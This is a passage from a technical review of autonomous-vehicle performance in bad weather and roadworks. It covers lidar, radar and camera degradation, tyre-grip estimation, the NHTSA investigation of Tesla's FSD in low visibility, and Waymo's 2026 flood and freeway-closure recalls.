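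| Lidar alone | 86.0 | 73.5 |
| Lidar and radar | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Lidar and radar, extra weight on movement | 90.0 | 75.0 |

Replacing lidar with radar lowered detection scores by about 8 points in clear weather, and giving extra weight to movement recovered only part of that loss. In simulated fog and rain, which weaken lidar, the same replacement improved detection substantially. The benefit carried over to MAN TruckScenes, a set of real recordings from trucks. The method is likely weaker for pedestrians walking straight across the radar's view, because they show almost no speed and would get little of the extra weight.

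### Cleaning the data

Software can remove many snowflakes from lidar data because their points tend to be isolated, while the points on a car or a wall lie close together. A typical filter counts the neighbours within a small radius of each point and deletes the point if there are too few. The radius has to grow with distance because the laser beams spread out. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, their points on a wall are 3.5 cm apart at 10 m and 17 cm apart at 50 m, so a filter with a fixed radius of 10 cm would keep the wall at 10 m but delete it at 50 m.

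Even a well-designed filter can delete points that belong to real objects. A distant pedestrian in fog may return only a handful of points, which look much like snow. The benefit of filtering also varies. When Yang and Bos deleted the snowflakes from two sets of winter recordings, detection improved in one and barely changed in the other. Filtering cannot help when the lidar has discarded a car's echo in favour of stronger echoes from the fog, as happened in Ikeda and colleagues' car park. The software needs the complete light signal to recover that echo.

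For camera images, the fog equation from the previous section can be run backwards. Solving it for the object's brightness in clear air gives

$$J = \frac{I - A\,(1 - e^{-\alpha d})}{e^{-\alpha d}}$$

To restore a foggy image, the software needs the fog's density and brightness and the distance $d$ to each object, which a single camera does not measure. Dividing by $e^{-\alpha d}$ also amplifies noise, which is a more basic problem. At the limit of visibility, $e^{-\alpha d}$ is 0.05, so the division multiplies noise by 20. Random variation equal to 1% of the fog's brightness in the foggy image becomes 20% in the restored one, enough to hide many of the objects that the restoration was supposed to reveal.

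Neural networks can restore images more cleanly because they have learned what roads usually look like. But they can also fill in plausible detail that was not in the scene, which is dangerous if it makes an occupied road look empty. A restored image is therefore useful mainly if it improves detection, however good it looks to a person.

### Training on real and simulated weather

A detector trained only in clear weather does badly in fog partly because its training data included no fog. In Panwar and colleagues' simulations, training on foggy images recovered most of the lost accuracy.

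Real recordings of bad weather are the best training material, but they are scarce and hard to label because fog also hides vehicles from the people labeling them. Developers can avoid both problems through simulation, by taking a clear scene in which every vehicle's position is known, adding fog or rain with the equations for light loss, and keeping the original labels.

Some simulators apply weather to only one type of sensor. Yazgan and colleagues point out that in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, rain and fog mainly affect the cameras. The simulated lidar traces straight lines to the nearest surface and ignores droplets, and the simulated radar doesn't model how radio waves interact with rain. Adver-City, a bad-weather dataset made with CARLA, has the same flaw. A fusion network trained on such data would learn to rely on lidar in fog, which is nearly the opposite of what it should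 do on a real road.

Yazgan and colleagues degraded the lidar data with a physics model that simulates light scattering from randomly placed drops at rain rates of 12 and 40 mm/h. The model removes distant points and adds false ones close to the sensor. They left the radar data unchanged, arguing that fog and rain hardly affect radar and that nobody has a validated model of how it degrades. This choice is defensible for fog, but for heavy rain it probably overstates the radar's performance, because radar loses signal to large drops and much more to a film of water on its cover. The improvement they report from replacing lidar with radar is therefore best read as what a radar with a clean, dry cover could achieve.

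### Noticing that the view has gone

Sensor degradation is hard to detect because a sensor that misses a car produces much the same output as one facing an empty road. The software has to rely on indirect signs, such as lane markings fading at a shorter distance than usual or fewer laser pulses coming back from the road surface. In the hall in Ingolstadt, fog removed most of the lidar points on the floor, a drop that software could easily detect. The software can also compare sensors. If the radar detects a vehicle 60 m ahead and the camera doesn't, the camera may be at fault. A vehicle with only cameras can't compare different types of sensor, but it can compare one camera with another.

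Once the vehicle has estimated how far it can see, it can calculate a safe speed from the stopping-distance formula. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, an automated driving system that reacts in 0.5 s can stop within 50 m from about 88 km/h. If a human has to notice a warning, look up and brake, which might take 2.5 s, the safe speed falls to about 52 km/h. These figures assume that the system detects every object as soon as it is within 50 m, but a dark or low-contrast object may not be visible until it is much closer.

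Late warnings are of little use at highway speed. At 105 km/h, a driver who needs 2.5 s to react covers 73 m before braking and another 54 m while stopping. To stop before a stationary obstacle, the driver needs the warning at least 4.4 s before the car would reach it at that speed.

Sensitive detectors can raise frequent false alarms. A detector that checked visibility once a second and was wrong 0.1% of the time would give a false alarm about every 17 minutes, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it. A driverless car would instead slow down or stop needlessly, and stopping in a traffic lane in fog risks a rear-end crash.

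*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models that interpret both images and text can recognise poor visibility. It contains more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions based on about 1,300 moments in the K-Radar recordings. The questions cover how well a given sensor can observe an object, whether the sensors agree with each other, where the danger lies, and which action or path is safe. AI models drafted the labels and questions, and people with advanced training in computer science and engineering checked the questions and corrected the faulty ones.

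The models Yan and colleagues tested were poor at judging how much each sensor could observe. Many chose cautious actions when visibility was bad, but they often could not identify the source of the danger or say which paths were safe. Such general caution would help a car slow down but not steer around a stopped vehicle. Yan and colleagues then trained their own model, first on questions about normal weather and then by reinforcement learning on bad weather, and it improved at all three kinds of task. They don't claim that good answers to such questions amount to good driving.

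### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, provides the most detailed public record of a system failing to detect degraded sensor visibility on real roads. The record concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 driver assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road at all times.

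Tesla cars once used radar as well as cameras. In mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone and sent its cars software meant to detect when the cameras could not see properly.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y using FSD killed a 71-year-old woman on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix, Arizona. According to the IT之家 news report *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), she had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier crash in sun glare. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the parties settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

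NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including the fatal Arizona crash and one with a reported injury. NHTSA sent Tesla its first questions on 5 November (*Information Request ID PE24031-01*, 2024). Tesla asked the agency to keep parts of its initial answer confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024), so outsiders can see only some of the evidence.

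NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and replaced it with an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) says that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD warned the driver late or not at all. In each of those crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

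The focus of the investigation had also changed. In 2024 investigators suspected that FSD failed to react properly to poor visibility. By 2026 they suspected that it failed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The second failure is arguably more serious in a Level 2 system, because its safety depends on the driver knowing when to step in.

Tesla began work on an update to its detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That is a weak result, because the update may not have prevented even those three and would apparently not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA's new analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and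 the agency planned to examine six more recent incidents.

The count of nine crashes among millions of vehicles is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Nobody has published how far FSD drives in fog or glare either, so the investigation establishes how the system can fail but not how often it does.

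On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far FSD's sensors can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area and then issue an alert. It asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train two versions of its detection software, and how often each version was right and wrong. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Both changes make the warning easier to miss, though they may also have made false alarms less annoying.

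In the letter, the agency quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they are accurate. One from Tesla reads "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk answered a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying it "can operate in all conditions". The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening.

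Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but a few days earlier NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about crash data and internal documents on radar (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation appears to be still open. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) describes it as continuing on 5 December 2026, though that article is AI-generated.

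An engineering analysis is NHTSA's last investigative step before it closes a case or presses for a recall (Electrek, 2026). If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla declines to recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. The previous engineering analysis of Tesla ended in two recalls, which the company carried out with software updates (IT之家).

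### The dispute over camera-only driving

The investigation has revived an old argument about whether cameras are enough. Tesla's case has three main parts.

According to 试驾备忘录, Musk argues that more sensors can make a car less safe because conflicting data confuses the system, and that this ambiguity is riskier than relying on a single kind of sensor. Tesla developed its own high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, but dropped it on the grounds that it added more noise than useful signal.

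Adding a radar to a car's cameras can do harm if the software combines their readings badly. Suppose that in some fog the cameras miss 40% of pedestrians and the radar misses 20%, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian misses only 8%, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. A car that brakes only when both detect one has few false alarms but misses 52%, which is worse than cameras alone. Removing the radar is not necessarily the best solution, though, because disagreement between the sensors may be the earliest sign that one of them has stopped working properly.

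Tesla's second argument is scale. In a statement included in NHTSA's letter, the company says its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that this lets FSD react safely to any strange situation, "no matter how rare". That is more than 200 million miles a day, far more than any robotaxi company can record. Data on this scale should help FSD handle unusual objects and behaviour and recognise faint shapes in fog, but it can't restore contrast that never reached the camera. Tesla also has to find the relevant moments in all those miles, and its admission that it could not uniformly identify crashes with FSD engaged suggests that this is difficult.

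The third argument is direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, Tesla described this in an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation of its cameras in glare. The technique presumably feeds the neural network raw light readings from each pixel instead of an image processed for human eyes. That processing compresses bright areas and discards fine differences.

This claim has some merit. In the earlier glare example, scattered light reduced the contrast between a pedestrian and the road from 50% to 5%. If a pixel showing the road collects 10,000 photons, one showing the pedestrian differs by 500, while random noise is only about 100, so the pedestrian can still be distinguished from the road in the data. However, an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels could also show a 5% difference. Raw readings should help mostly when the contrast is much weaker, or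 when processing has turned a bright area white. They can't help once the pixel itself is full. "Eliminates" therefore looks too strong. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether photon counting would have improved detection in each of the crashes.

Supporters of lidar and radar argue that different types of sensors can back each other up. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says that its cameras, radar and lidar complement one another, which is especially helpful in bad weather. Most of the big Chinese carmakers also treat lidar as a safety backup, and 试驾备忘录 reports that its price has fallen to the order of 1,000 yuan (about $140), low enough for cars that sell for around 100,000 yuan. The same article relays a lidar industry expert's argument that the rarity of unusual road conditions across the industry doesn't help a driver who meets them.

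Some of the evidence for radar may come from Tesla. The company gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers especially relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of using only cameras. The contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), summarising Electrek's reporting, says that Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras and that Musk overruled them. Musk reportedly wrote in private that combining cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than using cameras alone, but maintained at the time that no radar on the market was good enough. High-resolution radars are now common.

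In the conditions of the nine crashes, a working radar would probably have received an echo from a vehicle ahead that the cameras had lost, because glare does not affect radar and fog and dry airborne dust weaken it very little. It is less certain that the car would have braked. Older car radars measure height poorly and can confuse a stopped car with a bridge or an overhead sign, so carmakers often had the software ignore stationary objects. Lidar would have helped more in glare than in fog, which degrades it about as badly as it degrades a camera.

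No one has published a fair comparison of crash rates in bad weather between camera-only cars and cars with several kinds of sensor. Waymo's cars also differ from Tesla's in their software, maps, operating limits and lack of a driver, so comparing the two companies' overall records would not isolate the effect of the sensors. Still, the evidence supports adding at least a modern radar to a vehicle that has to drive in fog, dust or low sun. Tesla's strongest counterargument is that combining data from different kinds of sensor is difficult, but other developers appear to have done it well enough to put driverless cars on the road.

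### What robotaxi operators will drive in

In October 2025 Waymo said that its driverless cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but it did not yet claim the same for snow. The company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. That was less than a thousandth of the 100 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver. It was still testing its system for snow on public roads, on closed courses and in simulations, including one of a once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans.

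Waymo says heaters and automatic cleaners keep its cars' sensors clear, so that the cars don't have to pull over. It says the software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Each car also measures the weather and shares its readings with the rest of the fleet in the city, which could warn other cars of a fog bank before they reach it.

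Waymo says it sets clear guidelines for when its cars may operate in local conditions, but its account includes no figures for visibility, rain or snowfall, so outsiders can't tell how thick fog has to be before the company stops the service. Waymo suspended service twice in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026, but it did so because of storms and flooding, so those suspensions are little guide to the fog threshold.

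Tesla's public statements about FSD set almost no weather limits, although the system has fewer kinds of sensor. The company can do this because a human is supposed to take over when the cameras fail. But a driver who has read that the car can handle a whiteout may be slow to take over, particularly if the only warning is a silent yellow message.

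## Slippery and flooded roads

A car can detect every object around it and still crash because it overestimates how well its tyres grip. Suppose an automated car travelling at 50 km/h detects a stopped van 30 m ahead. It assumes a friction coefficient of 0.5, plausible for a fairly slippery wet road, and calculates that it can stop in 27 m. If the road is actually icy, with a coefficient of 0.1, the car will still be travelling at 44 km/h when it reaches the van. Antilock brakes keep the tyres close to the maximum grip available on the road surface, but they can't increase that maximum.

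Friction also limits cornering speed. A car taking a bend of radius $r$ at speed $v$ needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$, and its tyres can supply at most $\mu g$, so its maximum speed round a flat bend is $\sqrt{\mu g r}$. The table gives this speed for a bend with a radius of 50 m, and uses the earlier formula to give the stopping distance for a car at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.5 s. The last column gives the gap the car needs behind another car that brakes from the same speed as hard as dry asphalt allows.

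| Friction coefficient | Stopping distance | Fastest speed in the bend | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (dry asphalt) | 19 m | 71 km/h | 7 m |
| 0.5 (slippery wet road) | 27 m | 56 km/h | 14 m |
| 0.1 (ice) | 105 m | 25 km/h | 93 m |

A two-second gap, which is 28 m at this speed, is ample for the conditions in the first two rows but far too short on ice. Braking and cornering also use the same grip. Because the two forces act at right angles, a car that uses 80% of its grip to turn has 60% left for braking.

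In the United States, 24% of weather-related crashes happen on snowy, slushy or icy roads, according to federal figures cited in *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation* (Maanpää, Pesonen et al., 2025).

### Measuring grip through the tyres

A tyre can push against the road only if it slips a little. Under braking, the wheel turns slightly more slowly than it would if it rolled freely at the car's speed, and engineers call the relative difference slip. At low slip, the force grows with slip in much the same way on dry and slippery surfaces, then reaches a peak that determines the friction coefficient.

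Ordinary driving reveals little about grip. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² shows only that the friction coefficient is at least 0.2, which is true of both dry asphalt and most snow. A planner that used 0.2 would allow 56 m to stop from 50 km/h, almost three times the distance needed on a dry road. Some methods try to infer friction from how steeply the force rises at low slip, but Ojala (2026) points out in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that such measurements are noisy and don't always match the grip on different surfaces.

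Ojala's method, FrictionMap, analyses a drive after it has finished. It reconstructs the car's motion and tyre forces from satellite positioning, accelerometers, wheel speeds, steering angle and engine torque, using later readings to correct earlier ones. It keeps only the moments when slip exceeded 15%, divides the horizontal force on the tyre by the load, and selects the five highest results from every 20 m of road. It then fits a continuous curve, with an uncertainty range, to these points.

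On a simulated route with patches of different friction, FrictionMap's average error was 0.05. Standard methods that estimate friction during the drive were off by 0.26–0.29, or by 0.10–0.14 if they ignored moments with too little slip to estimate friction. Much of the improvement came from discarding this uninformative data. The simulated car accelerated, braked and steered hard on level ground, so its tyres often reached the limit of their grip. Ojala expects worse results from normal driving and has not yet tested the method on a real car.

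Racing cars are near their limit of grip much more often than ordinary cars. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) estimates friction as the highest ratio of horizontal force to load that the car reaches without slipping. The method treats the car as a single body, so the result is an average over all four tyres. On an ordinary winter road, this average could hide that the left wheels are on ice and the right ones are on asphalt.

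### Predicting grip ahead of the car

Slowing from 50 to 25 km/h takes about 9 m on dry asphalt and 74 m on ice, so a warning is much more useful before the car reaches the ice than after.

Maanpää and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the grip of each part of the road in a camera image. They used data from 1,538 km of driving in Finland, during which an optical road-weather sensor on the car measured the surface. The recordings also included lidar and thermal images, but the team had already found the ordinary camera accurate enough by itself. Four of their models predicted grip directly. A fifth classified the surface as dry, wet, snowy, icy or slushy, and looked up how grip had varied within that class in the training data.

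The models' grip estimates were typically off by 0.06–0.09 on test images from the main set of recordings, and by 0.09–0.14 on three drives from other days and roads. Dry asphalt has a grip of about 0.82 and snow usually 0.3–0.4, so errors this large would rarely lead to mistaking one for the other.

Maanpää and colleagues consider grip estimates accurate to about 0.1 sufficient for automated driving. That is reasonable on asphalt, where mistaking a grip of 0.7 for 0.8 makes the braking distance from 50 km/h less than 2 m longer than expected. On a slippery road, mistaking 0.2 for 0.3 makes it 16 m longer. The road-weather sensor that supplied the reference values is itself accurate only to about 0.1, and it estimates grip optically. The tests therefore measure how well the camera agrees with that sensor, and only indirectly how well it predicts a tyre's braking grip.

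Clear ice is especially hard for a camera to detect because light passes through it to the asphalt underneath. A wet road just above freezing and an icy one just below it can look almost identical, though the wet road may have five times as much grip. Temperature helps to tell them apart, but the air can be warmer than the road surface, and a bridge may freeze before the road on either side of it. Infrared sensors can distinguish ice from water because the two absorb different wavelengths, but the sensors often measure only a small patch near the car. Maanpää and colleagues' three extra drives covered snow, slush and wet roads, so they provide little evidence about clear ice.

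Roadside cameras could also warn a car about a slippery stretch of road long before its own sensors have it in view. *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features* (Ojala and Alamikkotervo, 2024) describes a network trained on images from Finland's roadside cameras and readings from optical friction sensors. It predicted friction better than earlier networks did.

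Other vehicles could do the same by sharing friction maps like Ojala's. Such a map has to be recent, because a wet road can freeze within an hour of the last measurement. It also only works if an earlier car braked or turned hard enough to find the limit of the tires' grip.

### Planning with an uncertain estimate

A cautious planner bases its speed on the lowest grip it can reasonably expect. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

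$$v = -\mu g t + \sqrt{(\mu g t)^2 + 2\mu g d}$$

where $d$ is the length of road the car can see to be clear. With 40 m of clear road and a delay of 0.5 s, the safe speed is 63 km/h at a friction coefficient of 0.5, and 30 km/h at 0.1.

The difficulty is what to do when the car is unsure which surface it is on. Maanpää and colleagues' surface-type model handles this by combining the possibilities:

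$$p(\mu) = \sum_c p_c\, q_c(\mu)$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that the surface belongs to class $c$, and $q_c(\mu)$ describes how grip varies within that class. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a 10% chance of ice at 0.1. The average coefficient is 0.46, which corresponds to a safe speed of 61 km/h, but at that speed the car would need about 154 m to stop on ice.

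A common remedy is to plan for the 5th percentile of grip, the value that the true grip should exceed 95% of the time. In this example the 5th percentile is 0.1, so the car slows to 30 km/h. But if the chance of ice were 4%, the 5th percentile would be 0.5 and the car would drive at 63 km/h, as if ice were impossible. A planner should therefore also weigh how bad the outcome would be, particularly near pedestrians or on a bend.

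The models' 5th-percentile grip estimates were often too high in new conditions. On the wet and slushy drive, measured grip fell below the estimate 17–33% of the time for the four models that predicted grip directly, but only 2% of the time for the surface-type model. On the drive through snowfall in the dark, it fell below the estimate 11% of the time for the surface-type model and only 3% for one of the direct models. The surface-type model also gave the widest ranges on the main test images, so a car relying on it would sometimes drive more slowly than it needed to.

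### Why standing water is a separate problem

Slowing down helps on any slippery surface. In a shallow puddle, it gives the tyres more time to push the water aside, but even a slow car can float or stall in deep water.

A rough calculation shows how little water it takes to float a car. If a 1,670 kg car were a watertight box 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, every 10 cm of water above its underside would support about 810 kg, or nearly half its weight. The tyres would lose the same share of their load and therefore of their grip, so a current could push the car sideways more easily. The car would float once the water reached about 21 cm above its underside.

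The car's sensors can't easily measure the depth of floodwater. A camera may record mostly reflected sky, and smooth water deflects lidar pulses away from the sensor, as a wet road does. Some pulses may bounce off the water to a nearby wall and back, which produces false points below the road. Radar doesn't reach the bottom either. Calm water can also hide a current, an open manhole or a washed-out road.

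A car with a detailed height map could estimate the depth of floodwater from the position of the water's edge. If a road slopes down at 6% into an underpass and the water begins 10 m before the lowest point, the water there is about 60 cm deep. This works only if the map is accurate and the road underneath is intact. Watching other vehicles drive through gives a rougher indication of depth, although a lorry can get through water that would float a car.

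### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood carried it into Salado Creek (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). Crews recovered it days later (KSAT, *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles*, 2026), and nobody was hurt.

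The car detected the hazard but only slowed down, which would have been sensible on a slippery road or in a puddle. Here it needed to stop before the water. The recall report does not explain why the software allowed it to continue.

The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads where and when flooding was more likely. On 24 April its safety board decided to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, all of which Waymo estimated had the defect. Because Waymo owns every affected car, it had applied the restrictions to the whole fleet before the recall began.

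The restrictions were only an interim remedy. They made a car less likely to encounter a flooded road but didn't correct how it would behave on one. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing one.

Nine days later, a storm in Atlanta exposed the weakness of the interim remedy. Waymo uses flash-flood alerts to help decide when to restrict its service, but an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued one, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

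AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a trip by one of the newspaper's videographers that should have taken 20 minutes but took two and a half hours. Her car pulled over into a flooded church car park, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stood there for 5–10 minutes. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, even though traffic was moving more easily in the other one, and an agent had to reverse it again.

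If her account is right, the second failure differed from the one in San Antonio, because the car apparently didn't react to the water until it was in it. A church car park also falls outside the recall, which concerns only faster roads. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict.

Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston while San Antonio was still closed to riders. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that pausing was responsible in the short term, but a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather.

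Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio in September (Karlis, 2026, *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*). It had updated its software to detect floodwater better and change course, and had adjusted its alerts to respond quickly to heavy rain, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). On 14 October, Waymo opened the service there to everyone, according to its *From the road* (2026). It is unclear whether the September changes are the final remedy that NHTSA asked for.

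Several of the Waymo cars that caused traffic jams in San Francisco on 18 November had stopped at floodwater, which is safer than driving into it. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that a car blocked one of the few passable lanes on Oak Street, where water was spouting from manholes. Other drivers had to swerve into deeper water to get round it, according to a *San Francisco Chronicle* report quoted in *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (Slashdot, 2026). Elsewhere, Waymo's remote staff took half an hour to move a stopped car into the right-hand lane.

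Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, an incident registry. Waymo suspended service at around 11 a.m. By then, one rider had spent an hour and a half trying to cross the city in a car that pulled over about ten times at flooded streets. This suggests the car was finding the floods one by one, with little advance information about which streets were passable.

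## Roadworks, road debris and traffic directed by people

Roadworks, like floods, can close a lane that was open the day before, and a car may get no warning. Robotaxis such as Waymo's carry detailed maps of lanes, signs and traffic lights so that they do not have to work out the layout of every street from scratch. When a crew shuts a ramp or moves traffic onto the other side of the road, both the map and the painted lines become misleading. The car has to detect the mismatch, work out where it may drive instead, and stay on that path even when another hazard makes the closed lane easier to take.

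### Finding the temporary path

Traffic cones are hard to detect early because they are small. The US federal rulebook for signs and markings, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, requires cones on freeways to be at least 71 cm tall. At 100 m, such a cone is about five pixels high in an image 1,280 pixels wide that covers 100 degrees. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart would get about two rows of points from it. A car at 105 km/h covers 100 m in 3.4 seconds. Cameras with a narrower view give more pixels per cone, but they cover less of the road.

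Cones along a closed lane can also be far apart. The manual allows a gap in feet of up to twice the speed limit in miles per hour, which is about 40 m at 65 mph (105 km/h). Software that only looks for obstacles would find room to drive between two cones, so the car needs to treat the whole row as a single boundary. A simple method links each cone to its nearest neighbour ahead, up to a maximum distance, and fits a smooth curve through the chain. If the maximum were 20 m, the method would fail to link cones 40 m apart. Raising it to 90 m could still link the row if one cone were missing, but might also join cones from two separate sites and block off an open exit between them.

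The curve doesn't show which side is open, so the software needs arrow boards, signs and the movement of other vehicles to determine that. Other traffic can mislead, though, because a works lorry may be driving legitimately in the closed lane.

Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested several of these steps in *ROADWork Dataset*, a collection of labelled images and videos from US work zones. General-purpose vision models did poorly on it. Training on the new data raised a detector's average precision for work-zone objects by 26.2 points and improved sign reading by 14.2 percentage points. The team also trained a model to predict where a car should head, and 53.6% of its predicted goals and 75.3% of its predicted paths were within half a degree of the correct direction.

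An error of half a degree is 44 cm at 50 m, which is tolerable in a freeway lane 3.7 m wide. But nearly half of the goals missed by more than that, and lanes between cones are often narrower. The test also scored predictions on recorded drives, so it can't show how often a car following the predictions would have entered a closed lane.

A car can also look for places where its map disagrees with its sensors. For *Trust, but Verify* (2021), Lambert and Hays searched data from more than nine months of driving by an automated fleet in six North American cities for such mismatches. They found so few that they relied on artificially altered maps to train their models.

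Once one car has found a closure, the operator can mark it on the map for the rest of the fleet. Road authorities can also publish planned closures, and the US Department of Transportation has created a common data format for this, the Work Zone Data Exchange. Both approaches depend on current information, but crews start late, finish early and move their cones during the night, so the map may show an open road as closed or a closed road as open.

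If the car's software still can't interpret a situation, it can request help from a person. In a 2024 account of its "fleet response" staff, Waymo explained that they can answer a car's question or suggest a path while the software keeps control of the driving. This suits a car that has stopped or slowed down, because at 105 km/h it would travel about 290 m during a ten-second exchange. Many cars may also need help at once. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across San Francisco, Waymo said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a surge in requests for confirmation delayed some cars and added to congestion.

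### Waymo's freeway closures in 2026

Remote help is useless if the car doesn't recognise that it needs any, as happened in Phoenix in April. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise signs for closed ramps, drove past them and entered roadworks on the freeway. The closures were planned, so in principle Waymo could have had them on its map. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including some to improve its awareness of closures.

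On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June, its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those with fifth-generation software that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June. With the update, cars recognised work zones better, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of pre-planned closures and allowed more remote assistance for cars that still entered a work zone.

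The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the next day a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280.

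Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesman said the cars' repeated entry into zones with workers and equipment posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department also considered the restrictions and corrective actions that had followed the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

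On the same day, Waymo stopped freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only markets that had them. It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall for closed lanes, number 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo had no final remedy yet, so its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the recall to unusual circumstances and said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the recalls filed that day were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

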